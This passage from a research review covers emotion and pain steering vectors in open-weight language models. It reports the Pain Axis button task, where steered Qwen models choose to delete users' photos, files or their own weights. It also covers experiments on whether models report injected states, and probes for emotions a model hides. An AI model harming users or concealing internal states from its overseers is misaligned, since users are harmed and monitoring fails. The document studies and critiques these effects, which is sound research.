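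To check that the chosen features mattered, the team repeated the logic test with random features. Because step 5 scales every direction to the activations, steering with random features was about as strong as steering with the original ones. Along the valence dimension, accuracy varied by 34.1% of its average with the original features and by 3.4% with random ones. With half of the original features replaced, it varied by 6.6%, excluding one outlying setting. This is good evidence that the strength of the steering alone did not cause the larger variation. It does not show that the features are specific to emotion, because features for effort or verbosity might have similar effects. Steering with such features would be a better control.

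E-STEER only partly excludes emotional words. Its prompts contain none, but the model can write freely, and the steering also changes the tone of what it writes. When Qwen continued short stories, the valence of its text correlated at 0.98 with the valence setting. A model steered toward low dominance might write hesitant reasoning, and that reasoning might lead it to check its work repeatedly and reach a different answer. The steering directions also came from prompts that differed in their emotion labels, so they are more directly linked to emotional words than Sofroniew's vectors are.

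### Whether the effect needs written reasoning

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think that it matters whether a model writes out its reasoning. They induced emotions in Qwen3-4B with prompts and with steering, then tested its decisions with and without a chain of thought ("thinking mode"). They conclude that for many tasks, steering "remains largely cosmetic without thinking mode."

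One test offers a choice between a guaranteed sum *S* and a gamble that pays *G* with probability *p*. The gamble is better on average when *pG* − *S* is positive. For example, a 10% chance of $100 is worth $5 more on average than a certain $5, because 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5. With thinking on and no emotion induced, Qwen closely followed this rule.

| Induction | Typical reasoning | Choices under fear |
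|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Neutral, treating the emotion as a reason to choose | Almost never gambles |
| Steering | Emotional in tone | Gambles less, but still more often as the odds improve |

Prompting produced calmer reasoning than steering but changed behavior more. In an illustration by Tak and colleagues, the prompted model writes that the user wants it to show fear and therefore turns down the gamble, while the steered model writes that it is shaking and can't take it anymore. This looks like another mismatch between expression and behavior, but the team did not score the tone of every response, and a prompted model may simply be following an instruction to act afraid. Mimicry easily explains the prompted result, but it is harder to square with the results for sadness. Steered sadness made the model more willing to accept unknown odds, as sadness does in people, while prompted sadness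 made it less willing. If steering only made the model draw on what people say about sadness, the two methods should have had the same effect.

Steering also made the model's preferences slightly less consistent, and more so at higher strengths, so some disruption is present here too.

The weak effects without thinking seem to conflict with Claude's one-letter choices, which steering changed without any written reasoning. This could be because Claude is a much more capable model, because its steering was very strong, or because the vectors acted on the options themselves. Models without thinking also often failed basic tests of consistency, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C, so an emotional effect could be hard to detect in their choices.

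Researchers could test how much of the effect depends on the written reasoning by swapping the reasoning of a steered and an unsteered copy of the model. If each copy's choice followed the reasoning it received, the text would account for most of the effect. If the choice instead depended on whether the copy was steered, the induced state would be affecting it independently of the text.

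## Steering models toward pain and measuring their choices

When Claude chose between activities by giving a single letter, the steering applied only to the words describing those activities. In *The Pain Axis*, Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg kept a "pain" vector switched on while models read a whole conversation and then chose between two buttons. The steered models often chose buttons that would delete a user's photos or the model itself, which they almost never did without steering. Their one-word answers, like Claude's single letters, left no room for emotional wording. The vector's effect on the choice is less clear. The models might have been trying to escape a state, might have stopped avoiding harm, or might have become biased toward a certain kind of answer.

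### Building a pain vector

Text about pain is often also about injury, fear or sadness, so a vector built from painful stories could pick up any of these. To isolate pain, Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five describe pain in a broad sense: physical pain, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure or confusion. The other five are controls: fear, anger and disgust, things going badly in the world, harmless bodily sensations such as sunlight on the skin, and neutral statements. Each sentence ends with "I feel:", and the team recorded the model's activations there, just before it would answer. The vector is the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls, cleaned in much the same way as Claude's emotion vectors. Interviewed in *Researchers found a 'pain' signal inside AI models* (Lake, 2026),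 Berg compares the procedure to scanning a person's brain to see which areas light up.

The team repeated this for 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. On sentences held out from the calculation, a pain sentence scored higher than a control sentence 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. This alone is weak evidence, because the figure was 84% to 88% with averages of static word vectors.

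Sentences about numbness are a better test because they describe injuries but state that the person feels no pain. In every model, they scored well below the pain sentences but above all the other controls, so the vector responds to pain and, more weakly, to injury.

The pain vector's similarity to vectors for other unpleasant emotions depends on how one builds it. Its cosine averaged 0.12 with the fear vector and 0.21 with the negative-emotion vector. These values are low because subtracting the control sentences removes much of what pain has in common with fear and anger. When the team built every vector by comparison with neutral sentences only, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. The pain vector therefore represents what remains of pain after general unpleasantness is removed. Sadness, which was not among the controls, had the largest remaining overlap, at 0.38.

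The team also used 420 short conversations to test whose pain the vector represents. In all 25 models, readings were higher when a user insulted or gaslit the model than when a user described their own suffering. Salvaggio (2026), in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, suggests that the vector may track whoever is about to speak, though this result alone could also be a sign that it represents the model's own pain. A further test supports Salvaggio's suggestion. When the team swapped the roles, so that the assistant delivered the insults and the user was about to reply, the gap was almost as large.

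Ferrara found that the result also depends on the layer. In Qwen 2.5 32B, only 15 of 64 layers gave clearly higher readings for insults aimed at the assistant than for the same insults aimed at a coworker or the user. In the late layers, insults aimed at someone else scored higher.

### What the steered models write

Tagliabue and colleagues tested how the vector affects free text by adding it while all 25 models completed 50 neutral prompts, such as "I put the receipts in the drawer. I feel:". At low doses, the models wrote about vague discomfort, such as being trapped in the drawer. At higher doses, they called themselves worthless, unloved or a failure, and at the highest doses, most of them repeated themselves or wrote nonsense. Subtracting the vector produced text that mixed calm and concern.

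The models rarely wrote about pain. The words "pain" and "hurt" appeared in 9.9% of completions from instruction-tuned models, which are further trained as assistants, and in 0.8% from base models. Bodily language was almost absent, even when the team used a second vector that promotes words such as "burning" and "excruciating". The team suggests that a system without a body may have little use for representing physical pain. A simpler explanation is that only one of the five pain categories is physical. As Salvaggio points out, one would expect a vector built partly from grief, humiliation and repeated failure to produce language about worthlessness.

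Ferrara counted self-critical words, such as "guilty" and "stupid", in ten completions per condition from Llama 3.1 8B. The words appeared in three, nine and ten completions at three increasing doses of the pain vector. They appeared in at most six with the sadness vector and at most one with the fear vector or a random vector. However, at the two higher doses of the pain vector, more than half of the matches came from lists the model wrote itself, such as "a) Guilty b) Happy", so the counts overstate how often it expressed an emotion.

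### The button task

Researchers often study pain in animals by measuring what the animals will do or give up for relief, and people can take similar tests. In *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning*, Zhang et al. attached a hot metal probe to volunteers' arms and had them find out which button on a keypad cooled it.

An earlier paper, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), tested language models with a points game in which the prompt assigned a pain penalty to some options. A model could treat the penalty as just another rule of the game. Tagliabue and colleagues instead changed the models' activations, so they could compare steered and unsteered models on the same prompt.

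The experiments used three sizes of Qwen 2.5, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The released models mostly replied that, as AIs, they don't feel pain, so the researchers first fine-tuned them to stop this denial, using 1,684 examples with every mention of buttons and pain removed. In each trial, the model reads a conversation and then learns that it has two buttons with arbitrary names, such as "violet" and "yellow". For example, one button relieves the model's pain but deletes the photos of the user's children, while the other flips a switch connected to nothing. The model has to answer with one of the names.

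Pressing the relief button turned the vector off in some trials (real relief) and changed nothing in others (fake relief), and the model was not told which. The results for the 32B model were:

| What the relief button also does | First choice, no steering | First choice, random vector | First choice, pain vector | Pressed again after real relief | Pressed again after fake relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
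| Nothing | 86% | 81% | 56% | 99% | 98% |
| Makes the next answer worse | 1% | 19% | 25% | 57% | 88% |
| Deletes the user's files | 0% | 21% | 30% | 38% | 91% |
| Zaps the user | 2% | 34% | 52% | 58% | 97% |
| Deletes the user's photos | 0% | 15% | 55% | 24% | 94% |

No photos existed, and Salvaggio stresses that the model only wrote the name of a button. The choices are therefore closer to Claude's stated preferences than to the actions of an agent deleting real files.

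### Why relief doesn't explain the choices

In the first version of their paper, the team argued that steered models would harm users to relieve their own pain. The main evidence was in the table's last two columns, where models mostly stopped pressing harmful buttons once the steering vector was off. Salvaggio notes that the team removed this claim in a later revision, although headlines repeating it are still online.

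They had good reasons to remove it. The gap between real and fake relief was almost as large with a random vector (52 percentage points) as with the pain vector (58). Turning off either vector seems to have restored the model's usual avoidance of harm. The pain-steered 32B model also chose to delete the photos more often when the button offered no relief (75% of trials) than when it did (55%). When relief had no side effects, steering made the model choose it less often. *The Pain Axis* cites a replication by Allchin and colleagues that also found no relief-seeking.

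The team then tried tests that did not mention pain. In one, each press of an unlabeled button lowered the dose by a quarter of its starting value. The 32B model pressed it on 4.2 of 10 turns under the pain vector, 4.7 under a random vector and 5.0 with no steering. In another, OLMo-2 32B could call a tool that removed the vector. It did so on 2% to 5% of turns under the pain vector and 7% to 9% under a random vector. In separate runs, it removed a vector for general unpleasantness on 21% to 35% of turns.

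These results don't completely rule out relief-seeking, because the models may have been unable to detect relief. After a press, the activations for the earlier part of the conversation still contained the vector. The volunteers in Zhang et al.'s experiment had a much clearer signal, because the probe on their arm cooled down.

Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the pain vector might correspond to passive coping, in which animals exposed to inescapable pain stop trying to get away. The 32B model's low rate of choosing free relief fits this explanation, but the results for the other sizes don't. The 72B model chose free relief in 77% of trials under the pain vector and 74% under a random vector, and the 7B model chose it in 92% and 89%.

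### Harmful choices with unchanged factual accuracy

Once relief turned out not to matter, the team used buttons that only caused harm. Steering toward pain made the 32B and 72B models choose to delete photos, another model or themselves in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. This table gives part of the results for the 32B model:

| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
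|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, not flip a dead switch | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights, not flip a dead switch | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, not turn on a desk lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, not turn on a desk lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos, not their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
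| Send a false answer, not an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Agree with a false claim, not correct it | 0% | 11% | 15% | 13% | 3% |

At the same dose, the same model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with the pain vector (69%) and 137 without steering (68.5%). This is a single dissociation within behavior, because the vector changed the model's choices with almost no effect on its accuracy. Researchers who measured only accuracy would have concluded that steering toward pain had no behavioral effect.

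This result also makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the harmful choices. With 200 answers per condition, the test could have missed a drop of several percentage points, but a drop of that size would not explain the rise in photo deletion from 0% to 75%. The team also ran a control closer to the button task, asking 130 simple two-choice questions with the answers in both orders. The steered 32B model got 99.6% right, so it could still compare two options and choose the correct one.

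The 72B model's accuracy on these questions fell from 100% to 76.5%. If it made mistakes equally often on the buttons, it would choose the harmful one in about 24% of trials. It deleted the photos in 51% of trials when the alternative was the dead switch, so disruption could explain up to about half of the effect in this model.

### Fear, sadness and random vectors

Steering with the fear vector led to harmful choices in only 3% to 16% of trials across four pairs of buttons, no more often than steering with random vectors did. An unpleasant emotion is therefore not enough to cause such choices.

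Sadness is harder to distinguish from pain. Across ten pairs of buttons, its effects looked like pain's effects scaled down, to within about 8 percentage points. The team found a clear difference only after adding the desk lamp as an option. The sadness-steered model deleted the photos in 59% of trials when the alternative was the dead switch, but in only 10% when it was the lamp. The pain-steered model deleted them in most trials with either alternative.

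The two vectors may still differ only in strength. If steering toward sadness acts like weaker steering toward pain, and the model needs stronger steering to reject the lamp than to reject the switch, one variable could explain all four rates. Researchers could test this by weakening the pain vector until the model deletes the photos in 59% of trials when the alternative is the switch. If it then deleted them in about 10% of trials when the alternative is the lamp, sadness and pain would be hard to tell apart by their effects.

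The comparison with 100 random vectors is less favorable to the pain vector. On the five harmful buttons that also promised relief, the 32B model chose the harmful button in 44% of trials with the pain vector and 22% with the median random vector, but 22 of the random vectors had at least as large an effect as the pain vector. The pain vector ranked highest on the photos button, where its effect was larger than that of 95 random vectors. On the button that made the model's next answer worse, it was close to the median random vector, at 26.5% compared with 24.4%.

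### Ferrara's rerun and the order of the buttons

In November 2026, Ferrara ran a version of the task on the 7B and 32B models, with and without the fine-tuning. The original result did not depend on the fine-tuning. With the released 32B model, the pain vector raised the rate of deleting the user's files for relief from 0% to 38.4% and the rate of deleting the photos from 0% to 54.0%. Sadness raised both further, to 52.0% and 62.1%.

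The order of the descriptions had a very large effect on these choices:

| Released 32B model, pain vector | Harmful button first | Harmful button second |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the user's files for relief | 67.3% | 9.4% |
| Deletes the user's photos for relief | 92.1% | 15.8% |

Without steering, the model never chose these buttons in either order. Much of the effect of steering was therefore to make the model favor whichever button came first. The original experiment has the same weakness. Tagliabue and colleagues report that when the photos button came first, with the dead switch as the alternative, raising the dose by half cut the deletion rate from 95% to 40%. When the photos button came second, the rate rose to 71%.

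Ferrara also repeated the comparison with the desk lamp. These are the rates of deleting the user's photos:

| Model | No steering | Random | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, released | 1.7% | 28.2% | 19.8% | 44.3% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 1.7% | 15.3% | 7.2% | 29.5% |
| 32B, released | 0.0% | 22.5% | 29.2% | 80.2% |
| 32B, fine-tuned | 0.0% | 7.7% | 15.8% | 83.4% |

Pain had a larger effect than sadness in all four models. But when the alternative was the dead switch, the released 32B model deleted the photos equally often under pain and sadness, about 56% of the time. So the finding that pain differs from sadness holds only for some alternatives. Both teams used Qwen 2.5 for the button-choice experiments, and nobody has yet repeated them on another model family.

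### Lost harm avoidance or a biased answer

The harmful button came first in half of trials, so a model that ignored the descriptions and always chose the first button would choose the harmful one half the time, as would a model that chose at random. If steering only stopped a model from avoiding harm, and nothing else favored either button, the rate should be at most about 50%. The released 32B model's rates for the relief buttons, 38% and 54%, are close to or below that level, as are all the 7B model's rates against the lamp.

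The 32B model's rates of 80% to 94% against the lamp or the spam folder are too high for this explanation, so something made the harmful button more likely than the harmless one. A preference for harm would explain this, but Tagliabue and colleagues found evidence against it when they asked the model which button would be "better" to press and which would be "worse". Without steering, the model always named the harmless button as better and the harmful one as worse. Under the pain vector, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. A model that preferred harm would name the harmful button as better and the harmless one as worse, but the steered model never gave that pair of answers.

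The choices therefore look like a response bias toward naming the harmful button, combined with weaker avoidance of harm. This could happen if the vector favors whichever description is closest to loss or hurt. Such a bias would also explain why steering hardly changed how often the model lied to the user or agreed with false claims, since those options don't describe a loss. Offering a button that restores the children's photos after an accidental deletion would test this. If steered models chose it as often as the harmful button, the emotional content of the description would be attracting them, whether or not the button did harm.

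This kind of bias is a behavioral effect of an internal change, and it appears without any emotional text from the model. But it doesn't require a state that works like pain, and there is little evidence that models rely on this direction when nobody steers them. Conversations in which users insult, gaslight or dismiss the model raise the pain reading, but across 140 of them the model never chose the harmful button in 560 first choices. The team also removed the direction from all 25 models and had them reply to hostile users. The replies were essentially the same as before in 24 models, while Gemma 2 2B sometimes treated the hostility as a joke.

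Neither result is conclusive. The models had already shown little distress in those conversations, so removing the direction could not have changed much. Insults may also move the activations too little to affect a choice, since even steering at half the usual strength left most button choices close to their unsteered rates.

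## Asking models to report an injected pain state

Steering toward pain changes which button a model chooses, but the button task doesn't show whether the model can detect the change. Ferrara asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B directly. At about the dose that changed the button choices, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials, although a simple probe could detect the state in their activations almost perfectly. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that this state is absent. The reason the models don't report it is less clear, because other researchers have found ways of asking that get similar models to report an injected concept.

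### Steering during a task, then asking

Each trial starts with one of 120 neutral tasks. Ferrara adds a vector while the model reads the task and writes its answer, then asks in a new turn what changed. The model picks one of five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing. Ferrara calls the question a research check in one wording, describes injecting patterns into the network in another, and only asks "how do you feel right now?" in a third.

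Ferrara tested vectors for pain, sadness and fear, along with three random directions. The four doses ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 times the average length of the activations at that layer. The button experiments used a dose of roughly 0.6.

The main comparison puts the same transcript through the model twice. In the state condition, Ferrara adds the vector again over the task and the answer, but not over the question or the report. In the text-only condition, the model processes exactly the same words, including anything the steering did to its answer, with no vector. Each comparison or check rules out a different explanation:

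| Comparison or check | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Sham trials, with no vector at any point | The model claims a change whatever happens |
| Text only | The model infers the emotion by reading its own altered answer |
| Random vectors that disrupt the output equally | The model notices a disturbance, not pain |
| A probe on the activations before the report | The information has faded by the time the model answers |
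| A model trained to report the state | The questions or the scoring would miss a correct report |

Ferrara rescaled each random vector until it changed the model's next-token probabilities as much as the pain vector did, to within about 3%.

An extension of the experiment with other vectors shows why the text-only condition matters. When steered toward a topic such as the ocean or bread, Llama chose the right topic from a pair in 88% to 97% of trials at the two higher doses. It did equally well from the text alone, because its steered answers were about that topic, so its accuracy doesn't demonstrate introspection.

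### What the models reported

Ferrara tested each Qwen model both as released and after the fine-tuning from *The Pain Axis* that stops it denying feelings (the "no-denial" versions). The tests of Llama and the two 7B versions of Qwen covered 108 combinations of model, wording, dose and emotion, with 120 trials each. In 106 of these combinations, the model never named the injected emotion with the state present while failing to name it from the text alone. This happened in one trial in each of the other two.

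Zero out of 120 still allows for a small effect. If the state made the difference in a fraction *p* of trials, the chance of seeing no such trial would be

(1 − *p*)^120,

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.5%. In those 106 combinations, the state could therefore have added up to 2.5 percentage points without showing up. An ability that weak would be of little use for monitoring.

In 35 of the 36 combinations for pain alone, the three models never named pain. The exception was Llama at the highest dose, which named pain in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. Across both versions, Qwen 32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with the pain vector. The released version reported no change all 17,640 times.

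One result suggested that Llama detected the injected state without naming it. With the wording about injected patterns and the highest dose of pain, Llama reported some change with the injection but none from the text in 8 of 120 trials, and the reverse never happened. Chance might produce a few such results across 108 combinations, but eight trials to none would be unusual even then.

Ferrara also asked the question right after the models chose a button, so the same trials measured both behavior and self-report. Under the pain vector, Qwen 32B reported no change in all 1,212 trials, including the 373 in which it had just chosen to delete the user's files or photos. This is a single dissociation, because the vector changed the choices but not the reports. After a harmful choice, Qwen 7B named pain less often with the vector added back (5.8% of trials) than from the text alone (15.2%). The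 button descriptions mention pain, so the text itself suggests the answer.

These results agree with earlier ones from other kinds of intervention. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the computations of eight open models from seven families and asked the models whether anything had changed. They distinguished real changes from sham ones no better than chance. Qwen 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated lower confidence after a real change, so some information about the change was reaching its output without affecting the answer.

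Similarly, in the pain study, steering Qwen 7B at the highest dose toward joy, calm, the ocean or music often raised the probability of the matching option more than that of any other. This happened in 15% to 55% of tasks, depending on the vector and the wording, compared with the 9% expected by chance. Steering toward pain or sadness had no such selective effect.

### What the activations contain

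The injected state was still present when the models answered. A probe on the activations just before the report separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy in every model. Without the vector, probes could only use traces of the altered text, and their accuracy was 58% to 77%.

Ferrara's probe result doesn't show that the model treated the information as a state of its own, because a probe can detect an added vector even in an untrained network. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to one of nine sentences and trained a probe to find which one. In a network with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Early in the network's training, the probe reached 98%, while the model's own answers were still at chance.

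Ferrara's trained reporter is a stronger test because it produces an actual report. Ferrara fine-tuned a small set of extra weights on 80 tasks so that the model would name the injected state. Every transcript used the model's unsteered answer, so the text was identical in every condition and the model could not infer the right option from it. After training, Llama, both versions of Qwen 7B and the released Qwen 32B correctly named pain, sadness and fear every time on 40 new tasks. Before training, they never named any of the three on the same transcripts.

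The training may have created an ability to report instead of uncovering one that was already there. When Ferrara trained the reporter on six vectors and tested it on five others, it named the new ones correctly in at most 6% of trials in Qwen and never in Llama. Qwen called sadness "pain" every time and usually called anger "fear". It seems to have learned labels for particular vectors and applied them to similar new ones. But training had never rewarded the labels for the new states, so the models may also have learned not to use them. Using different training, Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, raised a 7B model's accuracy at detecting injected thoughts from 0.4% to 85%.

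Without training, Llama did not favor the right answer, even though the information reached its last layer, where a probe told seven conditions apart with 99.5% accuracy. Steering toward pain barely changed the log-probability of the "pain" option (−0.01), while steering toward the ocean raised the log-probability of the "ocean" option by 2.22, making that option about nine times as likely. Some of that increase came from the altered text.

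### Emotional answers without an emotional self-report

At the highest dose, the five model versions named pain from the text alone in only 5 of 1,800 trials. This doesn't establish that the steered answers were almost free of pain, because the question was about the model's own state. Ferrara also showed the answers to an unsteered model as another person's writing and asked about their emotional tone.

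| Pain-steered answers from | Reader chose pain | Reader chose sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 24% | 6% |
| Qwen 7B | 25% | 73% |
| Qwen 7B, no-denial | 79% | 19% |
| Qwen 32B | 20% | 48% |
| Qwen 32B, no-denial | 15% | 53% |

The emotion was visible in the text, although the models did not report it when asked about themselves. In one steered answer, Qwen 32B offered to "help pinpoint where I am stupid". Tone and self-report would therefore give contradictory results here if a study combined them into one measure of expression.

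The outside reader is also a better baseline than the text-only report for judging whether a self-report contains private information. If a model named pain in a quarter of trials, that would not show that it had introspected, since a reader of its answers can do about as well. In the main experiment, the models named pain far less often than the reader did.

In three of the five model versions, the reader chose sadness more often than pain, so it recognized an unhappy tone more reliably than the specific state. The figures come from the highest dose, which was at least twice the dose in the button task, so they don't show how visible the emotion was at the dose that changed the choices.

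Both accounts of emotional output can explain this result fairly easily. On the imitation account, developers train assistants to deny feelings, so a model could imitate both the gloomy writing and the assistant's denial. Imitation of people in general would instead predict a report, because a person who wrote self-critical answers would probably admit to feeling bad. On the internal-state account, a state can affect wording and behavior even if the model cannot report it.

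### Asking while steering continues

In the main experiment, the vector was off while the models read the question and wrote their reports, which might have prevented them from naming the state. Ferrara therefore repeated the test with the vector on throughout. At a dose of 0.6, the no-denial version of Qwen 7B named pain in 1.9% of reports, and the other four versions never did. Llama answered that nothing had changed in 94% of its reports, and the released Qwen 32B gave that answer in all of its reports.

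At 1.5, the models often stopped answering in the required format and wrote in the voice of the injected state. When asked how it felt, Qwen 7B wrote "I'm a fake, I'm a fraud". The same steered model wrote "If I'm alone, I'm worthless" when asked about the tone of a neutral passage about a kitchen table, so the first answer may not be a self-report, even though it looks like one.

Ferrara compared each model's reports about itself with its judgments of a neutral passage under the same steering. Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself and 38.3% of judgments about the passage. Because these rates were so close, the first figure is not good evidence that strong steering lets Llama recognize its own pain. Of the five versions, only the no-denial Qwen 7B named pain more often in reports about itself than in judgments about the passage, by 2.2 percentage points. However, the comparison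 is not very sensitive at this steering strength, since Llama's margin of error was about 10 points either way.

Sadness and fear were partial exceptions. In six of 20 comparisons, the steered model named the injected emotion more often about itself than about the neutral passage:

| Model and injected emotion | Dose | About itself | About the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, fear | 1.5 | 37.2% | 7.5% |
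| Qwen 7B no-denial, fear | 0.6 | 11.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 32B, fear | 1.5 | 15.8% | 0% |
| Llama 8B, fear | 0.6 | 1.7% | 0% |
| Qwen 32B, sadness | 1.5 | 43.9% | 28.3% |
| Llama 8B, sadness | 1.5 | 5.3% | 0.8% |

In two other comparisons, the difference went the other way. The largest gaps are too big to be chance, but they might not come from introspection. When the model answered about itself, it could read its own steered answer, while the passage was a neutral one it had written without steering. At the higher dose, the outside reader found fear in 62% to 78% of the fear-steered answers, so the model may have inferred the emotion from its own text. Asking the steered model to judge its own steered answer as someone else's writing would test this.

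In the no-denial version of Qwen 7B, pain and fear vectors had nearly opposite effects at roughly the same dose. The pain vector strongly increased harmful choices, but the model almost never named pain. The fear vector did not increase these choices, but the model named fear in 11.9% of reports. This resembles a double dissociation between behavior and self-report, though a weak one, because naming pain and naming fear are different measures. A model biased against choosing the word "pain" could produce this pattern even if it had equal access to both states.

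### Removing the trained denial of feelings

In *The Pain Axis*, fine-tuning removed the models' habit of denying feelings, which might be expected to lead them to report pain. The original Qwen 32B denied having feelings in all eight test replies about its own state, and the fine-tuned version did so in none of eight.

But the fine-tuned models mostly replaced one standard answer with another. With the wording about injected patterns, the no-denial version of Qwen 7B chose "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials, including sham trials in which Ferrara had added no vector. The released version never gave this answer. After fine-tuning, Qwen 32B also gave it in 71% of sham trials. Without sham trials, these answers might have looked like a sign that the models had started to notice the steering.

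The trained denial is therefore not the only obstacle to a correct report. The fine-tuning may still have left some related form of suppression in place. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing the directions in activation space that make a model refuse requests raised the detection of injected concepts by 53 percentage points, with few extra false alarms. Ferrara found that the pain vector overlaps little with such a direction, but this doesn't show whether refusal suppresses the report. Repeating the pain test with the refusal directions removed would be more informative.

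### Models that do report injected concepts

Models can sometimes report an injected concept under other conditions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether they noticed one. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls this ability "highly unreliable". In one example, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capitals, and Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting, before its own steered words could have revealed the injection.

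Models can detect an injected concept more easily than they can identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-235B detected an injection in up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". It never reported an injection in 30 trials without one. Some of the detection may still be a tendency to agree, since under one setting the steered model also claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time.

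When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering before the reply, the model detected the injection about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when they had steered at later layers. The vector seems to help the model name the concept partly by making it more likely to write the word. Ferrara's main experiment also stops steering before the report, so it is unsurprising that the model failed to name pain there, but more surprising that it almost never detected any change.

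A model's answer also depends on how researchers ask. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a design much like Ferrara's with a related model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They steered the model during an earlier part of the conversation, stopped steering, and then asked about it. By default, injecting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. The signal was much stronger around layer 60 of 64 and faded just before the output.

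None of Ferrara's questions included such an explanation, so a better prompt might still get a model to report pain. The right prompt is hard to predict, because the same document made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate. A habit of answering "nothing" can't fully explain the lack of pain reports, because the vector did not shift the models' choices toward pain even when Ferrara made them choose between two states, with no option to deny a change.

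The layer where the vector is added can matter as much as the prompt. In the model that Rubin and colleagues tested, accuracy at naming the altered sentence was 89.6% when they added the vector at the first layer and 37.7% when they added it at layer 6. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the pain study, which of ten words they had altered. It answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. However, they had selected concepts that worked well, and the model still named a word in 37% of trials without an injection.

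Zou and colleagues also found that a small group of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, controls whether the model reports a change at all. In Llama, these "gate heads" are in layers 13 to 16. Ferrara added the pain vector after layer 16. If the two papers number layers the same way, the gate heads had already run before the vector was added, so they could not have responded to it.

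Ferrara repeated part of the test with the vector injected at layer 8. When choosing between two states, the models shifted toward the injected state for sadness, joy and the ocean, but not for pain. With eleven options, they chose the injected state in at most 3 of 60 trials. The late injection therefore doesn't explain why the models failed to name pain. It could still explain why Llama so rarely noticed any change, because the layer 8 tests scored only whether the model named the right state.

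## Telling a model not to express an emotion

When models in Ferrara's experiments were asked about an injected state, their answers did not mention it. Other researchers have put an emotion or a topic into the prompt, told the model to keep it out of the text, and usually found it in the activations. This is weaker evidence of a hidden state than it sounds, because the prompt nearly always names the thing to be hidden, and a model has to keep track of an instruction in order to follow it.

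### Probes for hidden emotions

Claude's emotion vectors follow the emotion relevant to the upcoming text, so they could miss an emotion that a speaker has but isn't showing. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tried to build a probe that would find a speaker's emotion at every token. They generated scenes that each began with a short introduction describing a character's emotion, and trained one classifier on the activations from that character's lines. The classifier had to choose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On scenes held out from training, it did much better:

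| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story whose characters have another emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The 76.0% accuracy for hidden emotion can't come from reading the displayed emotion. The hidden and displayed emotions always differ, so knowing the displayed one would rule out only one of the 15 options and raise the chance of a correct guess to 7.1%.

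But the introduction states the real emotion, and the model can use attention to retrieve it while processing the later lines. Those lines may also contain clues, because a model that had been told the character's emotion wrote most of the dialogues and may have left hints despite instructions not to. The neutral-topic scenes avoid these clues because the team took existing neutral dialogues and wrote only the introductions. Accuracy there was 38.6%, about half the 76.0% on the hidden-emotion scenes but still almost six times chance, so some information about the emotion does reach the activations on unrelated lines. Testing the probe on the hidden-emotion scenes without their introductions would show how much of the 76.0% comes from clues in the dialogue.

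Sofroniew and colleagues doubt that they found a lasting emotional state. On a large collection of ordinary documents, the probe's readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings contained little recognizable emotion. A probe for what people feel should respond to at least some of the grieving, frightened and angry people in ordinary text. The team suspects that this one learned quirks of the generated scenes instead. The held-out scenes came from the same process as the training scenes, so the probe could score well on them by relying on those quirks.

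They conclude from this failure only that Claude may either represent a character's emotion continuously in a nonlinear form that a simple probe can't read, or use attention to retrieve the emotion only when it's needed for a line.

### Emotion deflection vectors

The search for hidden emotions produced vectors that respond to ordinary text, but these vectors seem to represent the act of hiding an emotion. To make them, Sofroniew and colleagues generated 100 dialogues for each of the 210 pairs of a hidden and a displayed emotion. For each hidden emotion, they averaged the activations over the speaker's lines, subtracted the average for all emotions, and cleaned the result the same way they had cleaned the vectors from stories.

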